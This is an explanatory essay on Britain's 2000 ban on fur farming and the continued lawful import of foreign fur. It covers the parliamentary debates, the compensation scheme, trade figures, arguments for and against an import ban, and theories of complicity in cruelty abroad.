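# Domestic bans on cruel production that leave imports lawful

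## Britain's ban on fur farming and the trade it left lawful

Several countries ban a production method they judge cruel but still import goods made that way abroad, as Britain does with fur. Keeping mink for their pelts has been a crime in England since 1 January 2003, but a shop in London may still legally sell a mink coat made abroad. People still disagree about who is responsible for the animals on foreign farms, how much production the British law moved there, and whether Britain could now close its market to fur.

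### Production bans, import bans and sale bans

A "fur ban" can mean several different laws. A production ban forbids making a good within a country, either by a certain method or at all. It applies to farmers, and inspectors enforce it on farms. An import ban, enforced by customs officers, stops the good from entering the country but does not restrict domestic producers. A sale ban stops traders from selling the good in the country, wherever it was made.

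A legislature can ban the production, import or sale of a good separately. An import ban alone would shelter a country's own mink farmers from foreign competition, and a sale ban alone would let them keep farming for export. Britain bans only the production of farmed fur, which leaves an import gap because the same fur can still be imported and sold there.

### The Act of 2000 and its sister laws

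The Labour government that took office in 1997 had promised to end fur farming, though in a leaflet on animal welfare and not in its manifesto. According to the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food's *Fur Farming (Prohibition) Act 2000* (2000), the Act's official explanatory notes, ministers sent a consultation letter on 5 August 1997 and allowed six weeks for replies. They asked how to prohibit fur farming, which suggests that they had already decided to do so. Most replies favoured a ban, but the fur trade's associations opposed one. On 30 July 1998 Elliot Morley, the junior agriculture minister, told the Commons that the government firmly intended to legislate. A backbencher's bill stalled the following year, and the government then introduced its own, which became law on 23 November 2000.

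Section 1 of the UK's *Fur Farming (Prohibition) Act 2000* makes it an offence to keep animals "solely or primarily" to have them killed for their fur or to breed young that will be killed for it. It is also an offence to knowingly cause or permit someone else to do this, for example by letting land to a fur farmer.

The Act applies only to farmers who keep animals "solely or primarily" to be slaughtered for their fur. Raising rabbits mainly for their skins is therefore an offence, but raising them for meat and selling the skins as a by-product is not. Shearing angora rabbits or alpacas without killing them is also lawful. In the Commons debate of May 2000, the Conservative member Owen Paterson complained that the law could treat two rabbits differently even if they were kept in neighbouring cages under identical conditions (Hansard 2000). He was right, because the Act prohibits farming for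 a particular purpose and sets no rules on cage sizes or methods of killing. Ministers defended that choice as a matter of public morality.

A court could at first fine an offender up to £20,000; since 2015 the fine has had no upper limit. The court can also order the forfeiture and destruction of the animals. For mink, the test of purpose soon mattered less in England, because Defra's *Mink Keeping (Prohibition) (England) Order 2004* (2004) prohibited keeping them at all. (Defra, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, had by then replaced the agriculture ministry.)

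Farmers got time and money to leave the business. The offence could not take effect before 1 January 2003, which left them two years to kill their stock, give staff notice and find another use for the land. The Act also required the minister to set up a compensation scheme, and the main dispute was over the amount. According to FWi's *Fur farmers demand 7.5m pay-off* (2000), a report in the farming press, farmers wanted £7.5 million and ministers had proposed £1.5 million.

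The scheme that emerged paid four times a farm's average annual net profit, along with some closure costs and a sum for breeding females that shrank the longer a farmer stayed open. Mr Justice Stanley Burnton (2003) set out the formula for the breeding females in his judgment on the farmers' High Court challenge:

(B × £40) ÷ X

Here B is the number of breeding females on the farm in February 2001. X is 1 for a farmer who stopped by 30 September 2001, 2 for one who stopped in the next five months, and 6 for one who continued into the last ten months before the ban. A farmer with 1,000 females would get £40,000 for closing early and under £6,700 for staying to the end. The government's valuers averaged a female's value over the year, which ranged from £100 just after mating to £37.50 outside the season. They then subtracted £15 for her pelt and rounded down to £40. The farmers objected that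 the scheme paid nothing for breeding males, which cost about £80 each, and made no allowance for premium breeds. As Hansard (2003) records, the High Court quashed the scheme on 13 March 2003. Ministers appealed, and did not try to recover what they had already paid. A replacement, *The Fur Farming (Compensation Scheme) (England) Order 2004* (2004), took effect on 31 August 2004.

The Act extends only to England and Wales. The Scottish Parliament passed its own Fur Farming (Prohibition) (Scotland) Act in April 2002, with the same maximum fine of £20,000. The offence covers companies and their officers as well as individuals (Scottish Government, 2002). Northern Ireland followed with an Order in December, and all three bans took effect on the same day.

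Scotland's last fur farm had closed in 1993, so the Scottish Act stopped no existing farm. It was meant to keep English farmers from moving north. Ross Finnie, the Scottish minister for rural development, thought it perverse for one part of the UK to pay farmers to close if they could then start up again in another. Baroness Hayman, who took the English bill through the Lords, had given peers much the same reason two years earlier, according to Hansard (2000). Legislators were therefore worried that production would move. They acted to stop it moving to Scotland, where a ban cost almost nothing, but left fur imports from across the Channel lawful.

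### How much farming the ban ended

Britain's ban closed few fur farms, because about 98 per cent of them had gone before the Act existed. Fur farmers brought mink to Britain in 1929. According to Hansard, the Liberal Democrat Norman Baker told the Commons that the country had more than 600 farms forty years later, 68 in 1982 and 13 by 2000. He credited the decline to public campaigns and a change in the national mood. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food also counted 13 licensed mink farms, all in England, and knew of no farms for arctic fox or any other species. By the time of the compensation case, there were ten farmers.

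Pelts are harder to count, because the law did not require farmers to report their stock regularly. A minister estimated in a written answer in Hansard (1993) that the number of mink on UK farms had fallen from about 100,000 in 1987 to about 47,000 in 1992. Another answer in Hansard (1993) put the number in England that July at about 33,000, by which time there were 13 farms. Press reports from November 2000 put output at up to 100,000 skins a year.

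These figures are hard to reconcile. If the 33,000 included that summer's young, the yearly kill must have been smaller than that, and the industry would have had to grow several times over by 2000 to reach the press figure of 100,000 pelts. If the 33,000 were all breeding stock, 100,000 pelts seems low, if anything, since a brown female raises five or six kits a season. The ban probably ended the production of tens of thousands of pelts a year, perhaps as many as 100,000. At the prices in the compensation case, about £13 for a brown female's pelt and £24 for a male's, even 100,000 pelts would have sold for less than £2 million.

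The farms were also empty well before the law required it. According to Burnton, most farmers killed their stock in March and April 2001, when the pelts were worth little or nothing, and the last finished at the end of November. In December, Morley told the Commons that, as he understood it, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no mink farms either (Hansard, 2001). British mink farming therefore ended about thirteen months before it became a crime, so any study of the effect on foreign output should start from 2001 rather than 2003.

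British farmers could not export their breeding mink, according to the judgment, because the animals might carry Aleutian disease, an infection that can kill mink. Hayman had told peers that farmers might sell some of their mink to foreign buyers. If production did reappear abroad, foreign farmers must have bred more of their own mink.

### The fur that may still come in

Parliament knew about the gap when it passed the Act. In July 2000, according to Hansard, Hayman told peers that the bill would stop people from importing live animals to farm for fur and from keeping them in Britain for export to fur farms abroad. Trade in skins and finished products would continue. Earl Peel said that allowing imports of these goods would be a double standard. The Earl of Shrewsbury predicted that foreign farms with far worse conditions would take over the English farmers' market share.

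Rules that Britain took over from the European Union bar imports of cat and dog fur, products of commercial seal hunts, and the pelts of certain wild species from countries that neither prohibit leg-hold traps nor meet agreed standards of humane trapping. The rules do not cover fur farming, which the Act bans at home, so fur from farmed mink, foxes, raccoon dogs, chinchillas and rabbits may be imported. Much trapped fur is also allowed. Backbenchers have since introduced bills to ban imports of farmed fur, but these imports were still lawful in July 2026.

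Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) is the fullest source on the size of the trade. It reports the responses to a call for evidence that the previous government held in June 2021, and its two most useful figures come from organisations with a stake in the issue. The British Fur Trade Association, the industry's trade body, valued imports of fur and fur products in 2018 at about $100 million (£74 million at the February 2026 exchange rate). Humane Society International UK, which campaigns against the trade, estimated that Britain imports the fur of around 2 million animals a year and accounts for about 2 per cent of the world market. Dividing the import value by the number of animals gives about $50 per animal, which seems plausible for a mix of pelts and finished garments, so the two sides' estimates of the trade's size do not obviously contradict each other.

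Other figures are harder to reconcile. The trade association and the International Fur Federation said that about 90 per cent of British fur imports come from the European Union. But the association also put European exports to Britain at $62 million in 2018, which is only 62 per cent of its own total. Perhaps one figure covers fur and the other all fur products, but Defra does not give enough detail to tell. The country that exports a coat may also differ from the one where the animal was farmed. Italy and France sell Britain many fur garments, but respondents most often named Denmark, Finland, the United States, Canada and Russia as sources of fur.

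The two sides disagree about whether the trade is growing. The trade association cited University of Copenhagen research in which imports grew sevenfold between 1999 and 2019, before adjusting for inflation. Humane Society International UK reported falling demand and pointed to shops and fashion houses that had dropped fur. Both could be right if much of the imported fur leaves the country again, and nearly half of the fur businesses that answered a question about where they sold said they sold both at home and abroad. The campaigners also suspected that some importers declare real fur as fake, which would make the customs figures too low. All these claims describe the market up to 2021, and Defra warns that they will not reflect changes since then.

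Even with errors that large, the trade is much larger than the farming Britain gave up. A hundred thousand pelts would be a twentieth of 2 million animals. If imports grew sevenfold, lost English production can explain only a small part of the growth, because English farms produced so little. The trade association also estimated that around 4,000 British jobs depend on fur directly or indirectly, whereas the Act closed 13 farms. Defra found little evidence for any of the job estimates, which ranged from 500 to 10,000, but the contrast may help to explain why Parliament found it easier to ban fur farming than fur sales.

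### Similar gaps elsewhere

Other countries also treat fur this way. Respondents to the call for evidence listed 14 European countries that restrict fur production, including Austria, Norway and the Netherlands, but listed only Israel and California as restricting trade. Britain has a similar gap between its production and trade rules for some foods.

| Good and place | What the law forbids at home | What may still come in |
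|---|---|---|
| Fur, 14 other European countries | Farming some or all species for fur | Fur from farms abroad, going by the list in Defra |
| Foie gras, UK | Force-feeding ducks and geese to fatten their livers | Foie gras from force-fed birds |
| Pork, UK | Sow stalls, narrow crates that confine pregnant sows (since 1999) | Pork from farms that use the stalls |
| Eggs, UK | Barren battery cages for laying hens (since 2012) | Eggs and egg products from hens in such cages |

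## Four views of a ban that stops at the border

People draw four conclusions from gaps like these. Campaigners and many MPs want to ban imports of the goods too. The ministers who took the British Act through Parliament thought it worth having even though fur imports continued. Some farmers and animal advocates warn against raising standards in one country alone, because production may move to countries with lower standards. The fur trade wants its goods to stay on sale, and defenders of free trade object to import bans on broader grounds. Several people quoted below hold more than one of these views.

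### Close the border too

On 10 March 2026 MPs debated fur imports in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where no votes take place. Labour MP Ruth Jones, who had requested the debate, was promoting her Fur (Import and Sale) Bill. She said the bill would stop fur imports into Great Britain and the sale of new fur products in England, with some exemptions, according to the transcript republished on Parallel Parliament (2026). The bill came before the Commons again in the 2026–27 session, according to UK Parliament's *Fur (Import and Sale) Bill* (2026).

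Parliament had already judged fur farming cruel, so most speakers argued that, to be consistent, Britain should not buy what it forbids its own farmers to produce. The Labour member Steve Witherden said, "If fur is too cruel to farm here, it is too cruel, full stop." Iqbal Mohamed, an independent, asked why the country was comfortable "outsourcing animal cruelty". Respect for Animals, which led the public campaign for the original ban, makes the same case in its briefing on the bill, *UK fur imports and sales*, and urges MPs to "finish what Parliament started".

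Danny Chambers, a Liberal Democrat, cited the cropping of dogs' ears as a precedent. The practice has been illegal in Britain since 2006, but people could still import dogs with cropped ears. A 2025 Act, which began as his bill, was meant to close that gap.

Campaigners also reject the compromise of importing fur only from better farms. Mike Moser defended the fur industry for ten years before he resigned and joined the campaign of Humane World for Animals (formerly Humane Society International). Jones told MPs that Moser visited a Polish farm where about 1,000 foxes lived in wire cages roughly a metre square, and changed his mind the next day when his dog greeted him at home. Moser now believes that no regulation or certification scheme can fix the welfare problems while the animals stay in cages. The European Food Safety Authority reached a similar conclusion in 2025, though Jones went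 slightly beyond it when she said that fur farms cannot meet the animals' needs. Her colleague Laurence Turner described the finding as being about the current cage system. FashionUnited's *Etsy bans animal fur as industry sentiments continue to shift* describes the authority as recommending cage-free fur farming rather than an end to fur farming.

Another argument is that an import ban would reduce the number of animals killed. Jones put British imports at £30 million to £40 million a year, equivalent to as many as 1 million animals. Humane Society International UK had given Defra a figure twice as high, but the trade has shrunk since then. Sarah Dyke, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, said the value of imports fell by 39 per cent between 2018 and 2023. Jones also argued that a ban would hasten the end of the world's fur industry because Britain is a trading hub for it. The argument about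 numbers is harder to establish than the one from consistency, which applies however little fur Britain buys. The number of animals saved depends on whether the sellers find other customers.

Speakers added that fur farms can breed new viruses and that fur production pollutes. Those would be reasons to restrict imports even if Britain had never banned its own farms.

Public support looks strong, although the figures need care. Respect for Animals and Mohamed both cite a poll in which 77 per cent of people wanted Britain to ban imports made by farming methods that are illegal at home. Dyke gave the same percentage as support for a ban specifically on fur. No MP spoke against a ban in March 2026, and Humane Society International reported that all 18 MPs who spoke in an earlier debate were in favour. These debates are weak evidence of how the whole House would vote, because a debate without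 a vote mostly attracts MPs who already care about the subject.

### A production ban is worth having by itself

Maria Eagle, the Labour backbencher whose 1999 bill prepared the way for the Act, deliberately left the fur trade alone. In her opening speech, recorded in Hansard's *Fur Farming (Prohibition) Bill* (1999), she told the Commons that her bill would not stop anyone wearing, buying or selling fur, although she cited a poll in which 86 per cent of people thought wearing it unacceptable. She said a ban on the whole trade would need "far too many clauses" and that opponents would be able to stop it. A wider bill would probably have failed too, since Conservative members talked out even her narrow one, as her twin sister Angela Eagle, by then the minister responsible for the subject, recalled in the 2026 debate.

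One member asked her whether the bill might drive fur farming to countries with lower standards. She replied that she did not see how the bill would reduce standards anywhere else, and that she could legislate "only in this country". That answers only part of the question, because the average mink can end up worse off without any country lowering its standards, if a larger share of the world's mink live in countries where standards were already low.

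The ministers who took over the bill gave a reason that did not depend on what happened abroad. Baroness Hayman told the Lords that nobody should destroy animal life without a sufficient public benefit, and Elliot Morley told the Commons that food is such a benefit and fur is not. Morley also said that his principal reason for the ban was public morality rather than the welfare of farmed mink (all three statements are in Hansard). On this reasoning, the ban succeeds once people in England stop killing animals for fur, even if imports replace every pelt they would have produced. The weakness is that if killing an animal for its fur is wrong in itself, paying a foreigner to do it may be wrong too. The Labour member Kerry McCarthy drew that conclusion in 2018, calling the imports "fundamentally illogical" because the ban rested on public morality (Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation, *MPs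 call on Government to ban UK fur imports*, 2018).

Some benefits were local, so foreign production could not cancel them. Morley said eradicating escaped animals had cost Britain about £5 million. About £4 million of that went on coypu, a large South American rodent, and the rest on mink. Neighbours complained of flies and smells. Eagle read out a letter from a retired brigadier who lived about 400 yards from a mink farm and described an "abominable fetid stench".

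A ban may also set an example. When an MP asked Morley in March 1999 what he had done to bring about an EU-wide ban, he replied that ending fur farming at home was the "primary concern" and that Britain had told the Council of Europe it opposed fur farming on ethical grounds (Hansard (1999)). In the 2026 debate, MPs credited Britain with being the first country to ban fur farming and said that 21 or 23 others had followed. Angela Eagle thought the British had made the arguments from scratch and other governments had then taken them up, although she considered the number of countries with a ban still quite small. The order of events is consistent with her account but does not prove it, since some of those countries would probably have acted anyway.

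Bulgaria's ban suggests a different way for such laws to spread. According to Standart's *България затваря вратата за жесток бизнес* ("Bulgaria closes the door on a cruel business"), parliament passed it unanimously and without debate, with fines of up to €10,000 for companies that break it repeatedly. Official statistics showed no working fur farms in Bulgaria, but Anton Kutev, an MP, said the law was needed to keep out farms that were closing in other European countries. Scotland had passed a ban for the same reason in 2002. If other governments think this way, the threat of displacement encourages more bans, and each new ban leaves fur farmers with fewer places to go.

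Finally, a production ban may prepare the way for a wider one. In a 2018 debate on banning the fur trade, Maria Eagle called the Act "a major step forward" but said it had not stopped the sale of real fur (Eagle, 2018). Yet in 1999 she had reassured opponents that her bill was not "the thin end of a dangerous wedge", and this promise that it would go no further was part of what made it acceptable.

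### Do not raise standards alone

Farmers who must follow a costly rule object to competing with farmers who need not. Witherden, who has many farmers in his Welsh constituency, took up their complaint in *Britain's red lines on animal welfare must mean something* (2026). He wrote that British farmers risk being "undercut by cheaper imports", and so being penalised for treating animals better. He argues that "A ban that stops at the border is not really a ban", but does not conclude that Britain should lower its standards.

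Gaverick Matheny, then an agricultural economist, and Cheryl Leahy, then a lawyer at an animal advocacy group, want stronger protection for farm animals. Their paper *Farm-Animal Welfare, Legislation, and Trade* (2007) contains the most developed version of the argument. They estimate that keeping pregnant sows in groups rather than stalls adds up to 3 per cent to costs, raising slower-growing chickens adds about 5 per cent, and keeping hens in barns rather than cages adds 8 to 24 per cent. If every seller bears the extra cost, farmers can pass it on, because people buy nearly as much meat and eggs when prices rise a little. Retail prices rise by a smaller percentage. Farm costs make up about 48 per cent of the retail price of chicken, so a 5 per cent rise on the farm adds about 2.4 per cent to that price.

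Imports change this calculation because a foreign farmer who does not bear the cost can keep the old price, and domestic farmers then lose sales if they raise theirs. Matheny and Leahy's main example is British pork after the ban on sow stalls. They also criticise a Florida referendum that outlawed the stalls. Animal groups spent more than $1 million on it, and it affected fewer than 2,500 animals in the state, or over $400 per animal. The benefit may have been even smaller, since shoppers in Florida could still eat pork from states that allowed the stalls.

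Matheny and Leahy conclude from this that banning the sale of a product does more good than banning its production. But they doubt that governments can often pass sales bans, partly because the World Trade Organization (WTO) might rule against these bans. They therefore advise animal groups to spend their money on campaigns aimed at retailers and consumers. A supermarket can refuse to stock cheap eggs even if a trade agreement obliges the country to admit them. In 1999, after years of pressure, McDonald's required its American egg suppliers to give each hen more room and to stop starving hens to make them lay again. Burger King and Wendy's soon made similar commitments. Matheny and Leahy expect less from labels alone, because shoppers tell pollsters they will pay more for better treatment but mostly buy the cheaper product.

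Fur campaigners now use the same method. According to FashionUnited, the online marketplace Etsy decided to ban fur from August 2026 after a 58-day campaign with more than 50 protests in 17 cities. Its rule applies to fur of any origin, so producers cannot avoid it by moving. But a company can reverse its policy, and its rule works only if sellers tell the truth. Jones told MPs that a popular website was still selling a fox-fur bobble hat as fake fur. Matheny and Leahy's doubts about the WTO are also out of date. Dyke told the 2026 debate that in 2014, in a case about seal products, the WTO accepted that a country may restrict imports on ethical grounds.

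Martin Gould gives a more recent warning in *Five insights from farm animal economics* (2025), written for Lewis Bollard's newsletter at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on farm animals. British campaigners often celebrate blocking a new chicken farm, but Britons ate 24 per cent more chicken in 2022 than in 2012, and imports almost doubled. Most of the imported chicken came from the EU, where conditions are similar, but a growing share came from Brazil and Thailand, which Gould describes as having no welfare rules. He expects national welfare reforms to face the same problem. His figures do not show how much of the rise in imports was due to blocked farms, and he accepts that fewer British farms may raise prices and so reduce demand slightly.

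Gould proposes regulating imports along with production, as California did with eggs from caged hens, or winning pledges from companies. He and Jones therefore agree on the ideal law, but they could disagree about what to do when a government offers only a production ban. Jones treats Britain's ban as an achievement to build on, while Gould's reasoning implies that such a law might leave animals worse off than no law.

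### Leave trade open

No one in the March 2026 debate opposed a ban, so MPs heard the fur trade's case from people who rejected it. Dyke said the British Fur Trade Association had objected that a ban would not improve animal welfare, would encourage illegal imports, would be impossible to enforce, would lead to job losses and might break WTO rules. The association instead proposed a five-point plan that included better labels on fur products.

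The plan rests on an argument from consumer choice. People who object to fur can refuse to buy it, and others can buy from farms that inspectors have checked. The industry assesses farms through a scheme called WelFur, which its Furmark label draws on. Dyke replied that a farm can keep its accreditation despite significant levels of illness and injury, and Turner replied that the schemes leave the cages in place. Shoppers also need to know what they are buying. Robbie Moore, the Conservative spokesman, pointed out that a garment with fur on it need only carry the words "Contains non-textile parts of animal origin", which could equally mean leather or bone. The argument from choice would be stronger if the law required labels to say "fur".

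The association's estimate is about 4,000 British jobs, including indirect ones, whereas Dyke cited a report for Humane World for Animals in which the sector employed 35 people in 2022–23.

Opponents of the original ban also thought the state was going too far. In February 1999 fur farmers called Eagle's bill "Draconian", according to Farmers Weekly's *Mink no worse off than pets, admit activists* (1999). The same article reports that the World Society for the Protection of Animals conceded that animals on fur farms are often no worse off than pet rabbits and ferrets. In the debate of May 2000 the Conservative Malcolm Moss, backed by the National Farmers Union, said that a government should regulate how farmers keep animals, not criminalise a lawful kind of farming. Patrick Nicholls asked Morley what the moral difference was between farming animals for meat and for fur, since nobody needs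 either. Morley answered that most people depend on meat as food. A free trader could extend Nicholls's question to imports and argue that if the British cannot agree on why fur farming is worse than meat farming, they have weak grounds for deciding the matter for Danish or Finnish farmers.

International trade rules give this some support. As Matheny and Leahy explain, a WTO member must treat imports no worse than "like products" made at home, and two products can count as alike even if one came from a much crueller farm. The principle guards against protectionism, because a rule about foreign farming methods can also shelter domestic farmers from competition. For that reason, developing countries have generally seen the EU's proposals on animal welfare as "disguised protectionism". That suspicion is hard to sustain for a British ban on fur imports, because Britain has no fur farmers left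 to protect and, according to the fur trade, most of the imports come from the EU.

Relations with allies may matter more. In 2000 even the production ban drew comments from Denmark, Finland, Italy and Spain and objections from France, though the Netherlands supported it. By 2026 Britain was negotiating an agreement with the EU on food and on animal and plant health. Angela Eagle would not say whether it would cover fur, and in May a group of MPs wrote that closer ties with the EU might prevent a ban on fur imports (Jones (2026), in *Cross-Party Letter on Fur Sale and Imports May 2026*). Witherden wants that ban, but he also expects the agreement to help Welsh farmers greatly. If Britain had to choose between the two, choosing the ban could hurt people with no connection to fur, such as those farmers.

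### Questions that divide the four views

Jones and Mohamed assume that Britain is complicit in cruelty on foreign farms when its people buy what those farms produce. Morley's principle covered what people do in Britain, and he left imports out of the law. The fur trade would let buyers decide for themselves.

Maria Eagle did not expect her bill to make conditions worse elsewhere, but Gould, and Matheny and Leahy, fear that production moving abroad can cancel much of what a domestic ban achieves. Fur may differ from pork or chicken here, because demand for it is falling. Jones said that world fur production had dropped by more than 85 per cent in ten years.

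If the animals abroad are worse off than those on the farms that closed, it takes less displacement for a ban to do more harm than good. McCarthy said in 2018 that many British fur imports came from countries with lower standards than Britain had before its ban. Turner said the overwhelming majority came from European factory farms, which may not have been much worse than the English ones.

A production ban could make a later import ban easier or harder to pass. Campaigners can appeal to a principle that Parliament has already accepted, and no domestic farmers remain to oppose them. But the production ban may also satisfy the public enough to reduce pressure for an import ban, and a government can sign trade agreements that rule one out before MPs act.

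## Whether a country answers for cruelty it pays for abroad

Campaigners accuse Britain of inconsistency for banning fur farms while buying foreign fur. Some opponents of the ban made the same charge in 2000. According to Hansard, the Conservative James Gray told the Commons that he would disagree with a ban on farming, selling and wearing fur but could see its logic. He thought a ban on farming alone was illogical, because he could still buy mink pelts in Calais and sell them to British shops.

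Gray wanted Parliament to reject the ban, whereas campaigners want to extend it. The inconsistency alone cannot tell us who is right. Campaigners also claim that the farming is wrong, which gives their argument three premises:

1. Keeping animals to kill them for their fur is wrong enough to be a crime in Britain.
2. People who buy fur from foreign farms support the same wrong.
3. A state should not let people support what it treats as such a wrong.

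If all three are true, Britain should not let people buy imported fur.

### What Parliament thought was wrong with fur farming

A country can make something a crime for reasons that apply only within its borders. Britain punishes people for driving on the right, for example, but does not object to it in France. Some of the reasons for the Act were also local, such as the smell of mink farms and the damage that escaped mink did to British wildlife. The argument for an import ban needs a reason that also applies to farms abroad.

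Introducing her bill to ban fur farming in 1999, Maria Eagle told MPs that wild mink range over territories one to three kilometres wide and like to spend much of their time in water, while farmers typically kept them in cages 90 centimetres long and 30 wide. According to Hansard, she said they could not behave naturally in such cages "in this country or any other". The Labour member Gerry Steinberg, supporting the government's bill in 2000, similarly said that cruelty "cannot be condoned in any form, regardless of where it takes place". Julian Brazier, a Conservative, asked him how he could then support a government that let in meat from countries with abysmal welfare standards. Steinberg agreed that this was inconsistent, according to Hansard, and wished the government had the power to keep the meat out. He accepted the principle behind an import ban and defended allowing the imports only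 on the ground that Britain could not stop them.

Ministers relied mainly on public morality, which is harder to apply to foreign farms. Baroness Hayman's test of sufficient public benefit has no condition about where the animal lives. But when an MP asked the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, to define public morality, he replied that it "inevitably involves subjective judgment". He added that European law lets each member state decide what public morality requires "in its territory" (Hansard, *Fur Farming*, 2000). Hayman told peers in November 2000 that the legal protection of animals reflects a society's values at a given time (Hansard, 2000).

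Opponents thought ministers had chosen this reason to get round European law. The treaty restricted national measures that hindered trade between member states, but Article 30 allowed exceptions for public morality. The Labour peer Baroness Mallalieu suspected ministers knew that a bill based on animal welfare would almost certainly break the rules (Hansard). Ministers cited Article 30 openly and maintained that the bill was lawful. Parliament heard two reasons for the same ban, and Eagle's covers foreign farms more clearly than the ministers' does.

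If fur farming is wrong because it offends public morality, selling a fur coat might offend the public too. In the poll that Eagle cited, more people objected to wearing fur than wanted to ban fur farming (74 per cent). Earl Peel cited a different poll, in which 81 per cent accepted farming animals for any purpose if welfare standards were good. Hayman answered that poll results depend heavily on the wording of the question, which is also true of Eagle's poll.

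Ministers nevertheless limited the ban to fur farming. In committee in October 2000, Earl Ferrers asked why wearing an animal's skin as a shoe was less objectionable than wearing it as a fur. Hayman replied that he was "focusing on the end product, which is not what we are trying to outlaw". She also said that someone who trapped an escaped mink could lawfully sell its fur. But she rejected his amendment to let people import live mink and kill them at once, saying that killing them for their fur, even on the day they arrived, was unacceptable to public morality. The exchanges are in Hansard's *Official Report Of The Grand Committee On The Fur Farming (Prohibition) Bill* (2000).

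Suppose a mink is raised on a Danish farm and killed for its fur in England on the day it arrives. Ministers thought this offended public morality. If the farmer instead killed the mink in Denmark a day earlier and posted the pelt to England, the law allowed it. The mink's life is almost the same in both cases, which shows that ministers prohibited only the keeping and killing of animals for fur in England.

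Public morality can also cover the sale of cruelly produced goods. When the European Union later banned seal products, it cited public concern that products from cruelly killed seals might be on sale in its own market. Hayman could have made the same argument about fur, but when Peel pressed her on imports, she told him that each country in Europe was entitled to strike its own balance between public morality and carrying on a business, according to Hansard. Her answer did not cover fur from outside Europe, although Ferrers named the United States as one of the three countries that farmed most of the world's mink.

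### How buying fur might support the farming

In 2026 Ruth Jones called Britain "complicit" in cruelty overseas, according to Westminster Brief's *Fur*. McCarthy (2018) asked why the country continued to "support the industry abroad", and Respect for Animals' *Support the Fur Import and Sale Bill* (2026) refers to "profiting from cruelty". These phrases could mean that Britain causes more cruelty, takes part in it or gains from it. Each is a separate ground for holding a country responsible, because a country could do one without the others.

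**Causing harm.** On this ground, Britain is responsible for the animals that foreign farmers keep to meet British demand for fur. A shopper may doubt that buying one coat makes a difference, since farmers do not adjust their herds to single sales. The philosopher Shelly Kagan answers this kind of doubt in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose farmers breed 1,000 fewer mink each time sales fall by 1,000 pelts. Someone who gives up one pelt then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering that cut, and so spares one mink on average. Critics such as Mark Budolfson reply that waste and stockpiling between the farm and the shop can make the real chance much smaller.

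This puzzle mostly doesn't arise for a whole country. Campaigners told Defra that Britain imports the fur of around 2 million animals a year, and producers would notice if imports on that scale stopped. Other buyers would take some of that fur at a lower price, so ending the imports would spare fewer than 2 million animals a year, perhaps far fewer.

A small share of the market does not excuse a country on this ground either. Owen Paterson, arguing against the Act, told MPs that Britain had produced 160,000 skins the previous year, against 25 million worldwide. His figure is well above the press estimate of up to 100,000. It amounts to 0.6 per cent of the world's output, but that is still 160,000 animals. To defend an import gap on causal grounds, a government would have to show that other buyers would take nearly all the fur it refused.

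People can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened without them. Christopher Kutz's example in *Complicity* (2000) is the bombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part. Any one of them could have stayed home and the city would still have burned, but Kutz holds each accountable for what they did together because each intentionally took part. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong was, how much the helper contributed, what the helper knew or should have known, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. On their account, the helper must contribute something to the wrong but need not want it to happen.

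Kutz's account fits fur dealers better than shoppers. A dealer who buys from the same farms every season is arguably part of their business, while a shopper may never think about the farm. Lepora and Goodin's account can include the shopper, though with less blame than the dealer. It also suggests that Britain's largest role was in trade. Gray said 40 to 50 per cent of the world's fur was traded in London, and Ferrers put the value at £400 million. If they were right, the Act ended Britain's small part in fur farming but did not restrict its much larger part in the fur trade.

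It is less clear whether the state itself is complicit, because allowing something is not usually the same as taking part in it. But Parliament had declared fur farming wrong, so it cannot claim ignorance, and on Lepora and Goodin's account that knowledge makes its tolerance of imports harder to excuse. The Act also made it an offence to knowingly cause or permit fur farming, which shows that Parliament was willing to punish people other than the farmer, though it did not extend the offence to ordinary customers.

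**Benefiting from wrongdoing.** Someone can benefit from a wrong without causing it or taking part in it, as when an heir inherits a stolen painting. Daniel Butt argues in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that such people can owe something to the victims even if they are blameless. Britain's benefits from fur include the coats, the dealers' profits and the tax on both. No one can compensate a dead mink, so the nearest substitute might be a tax on imported fur that paid for the care of other animals. Such a tax could partly meet the duty to give up the benefit, but dealers would still take part in the trade.

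The objection to benefiting from cruelty differs from the other two grounds in how it applies to second-hand fur coats. Buying an old coat probably does little to increase fur farming, and the buyer takes no part in the killing, but still benefits from it. Jones's bill would ban only the sale of new fur. That makes sense if the aim is to reduce fur farming or end Britain's part in it, but less sense if all gain from cruelty is wrong.

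### Respect for other countries' laws

A state might have good reason to allow imports of foreign fur even if buying it supports cruelty. Hayman's reason was that each country may judge for itself. According to Hansard, when Gray listed countries with large fur industries in 2000, Eagle repeated that Parliament legislates only for Britain. Ferrers asked whether fur farmers in Canada, Denmark and the United States were all immoral.

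Finns cannot vote for members of the British Parliament, and they may weigh the interests of animals and farmers differently. Brown and Hayman both conceded that their view of fur was a judgement on which people differ. Britain would also have to accept the same treatment from others, so a country whose people object to killing cattle could refuse British beef.

Supporters of an import ban reply that it would govern only the home market and would not forbid another country to make the product. A Finnish farmer could still farm under Finnish law, without British inspections, and sell to anyone else. European law had accepted this kind of ban long before the Act. In its 1979 judgment in *Henn and Darby*, the European Court allowed Britain to ban imports of pornography on the principle that each state decides what public morality requires in its territory. Ministers later used the same principle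 to explain the ban on farms, and Brown's statement of it closely follows the judgment.

The reply is weaker where the importing country is a large customer. *Animal Welfare*, conference proceedings from Fondation Droit Animal, says that bans on importing and selling a product have "extraterritorial consequences" because they affect foreign producers as well as domestic ones. Farmers who depend on one market may have little choice but to adopt its rules. A rule that admitted fur only from approved farms would intrude further, since someone would have to inspect those farms.

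English law on stolen goods suggests a compromise. Someone in London who knowingly buys goods stolen in Paris commits an offence if taking them was also a crime in France. A fur law on that model would keep out pelts from illegal farms abroad but admit those from Finland, where fur farming is legal. Few people would defer in the same way to foreign laws that allowed slavery. Yet in 1846, 13 years after voting to abolish slavery in most of its colonies, Parliament agreed to phase out the extra duties on slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. How much respect a foreign law deserves seems to depend on how bad the practice is. Parliament treated fur farming as far less serious than the gravest crimes, since magistrates try the offence and cannot imprison anyone for it.

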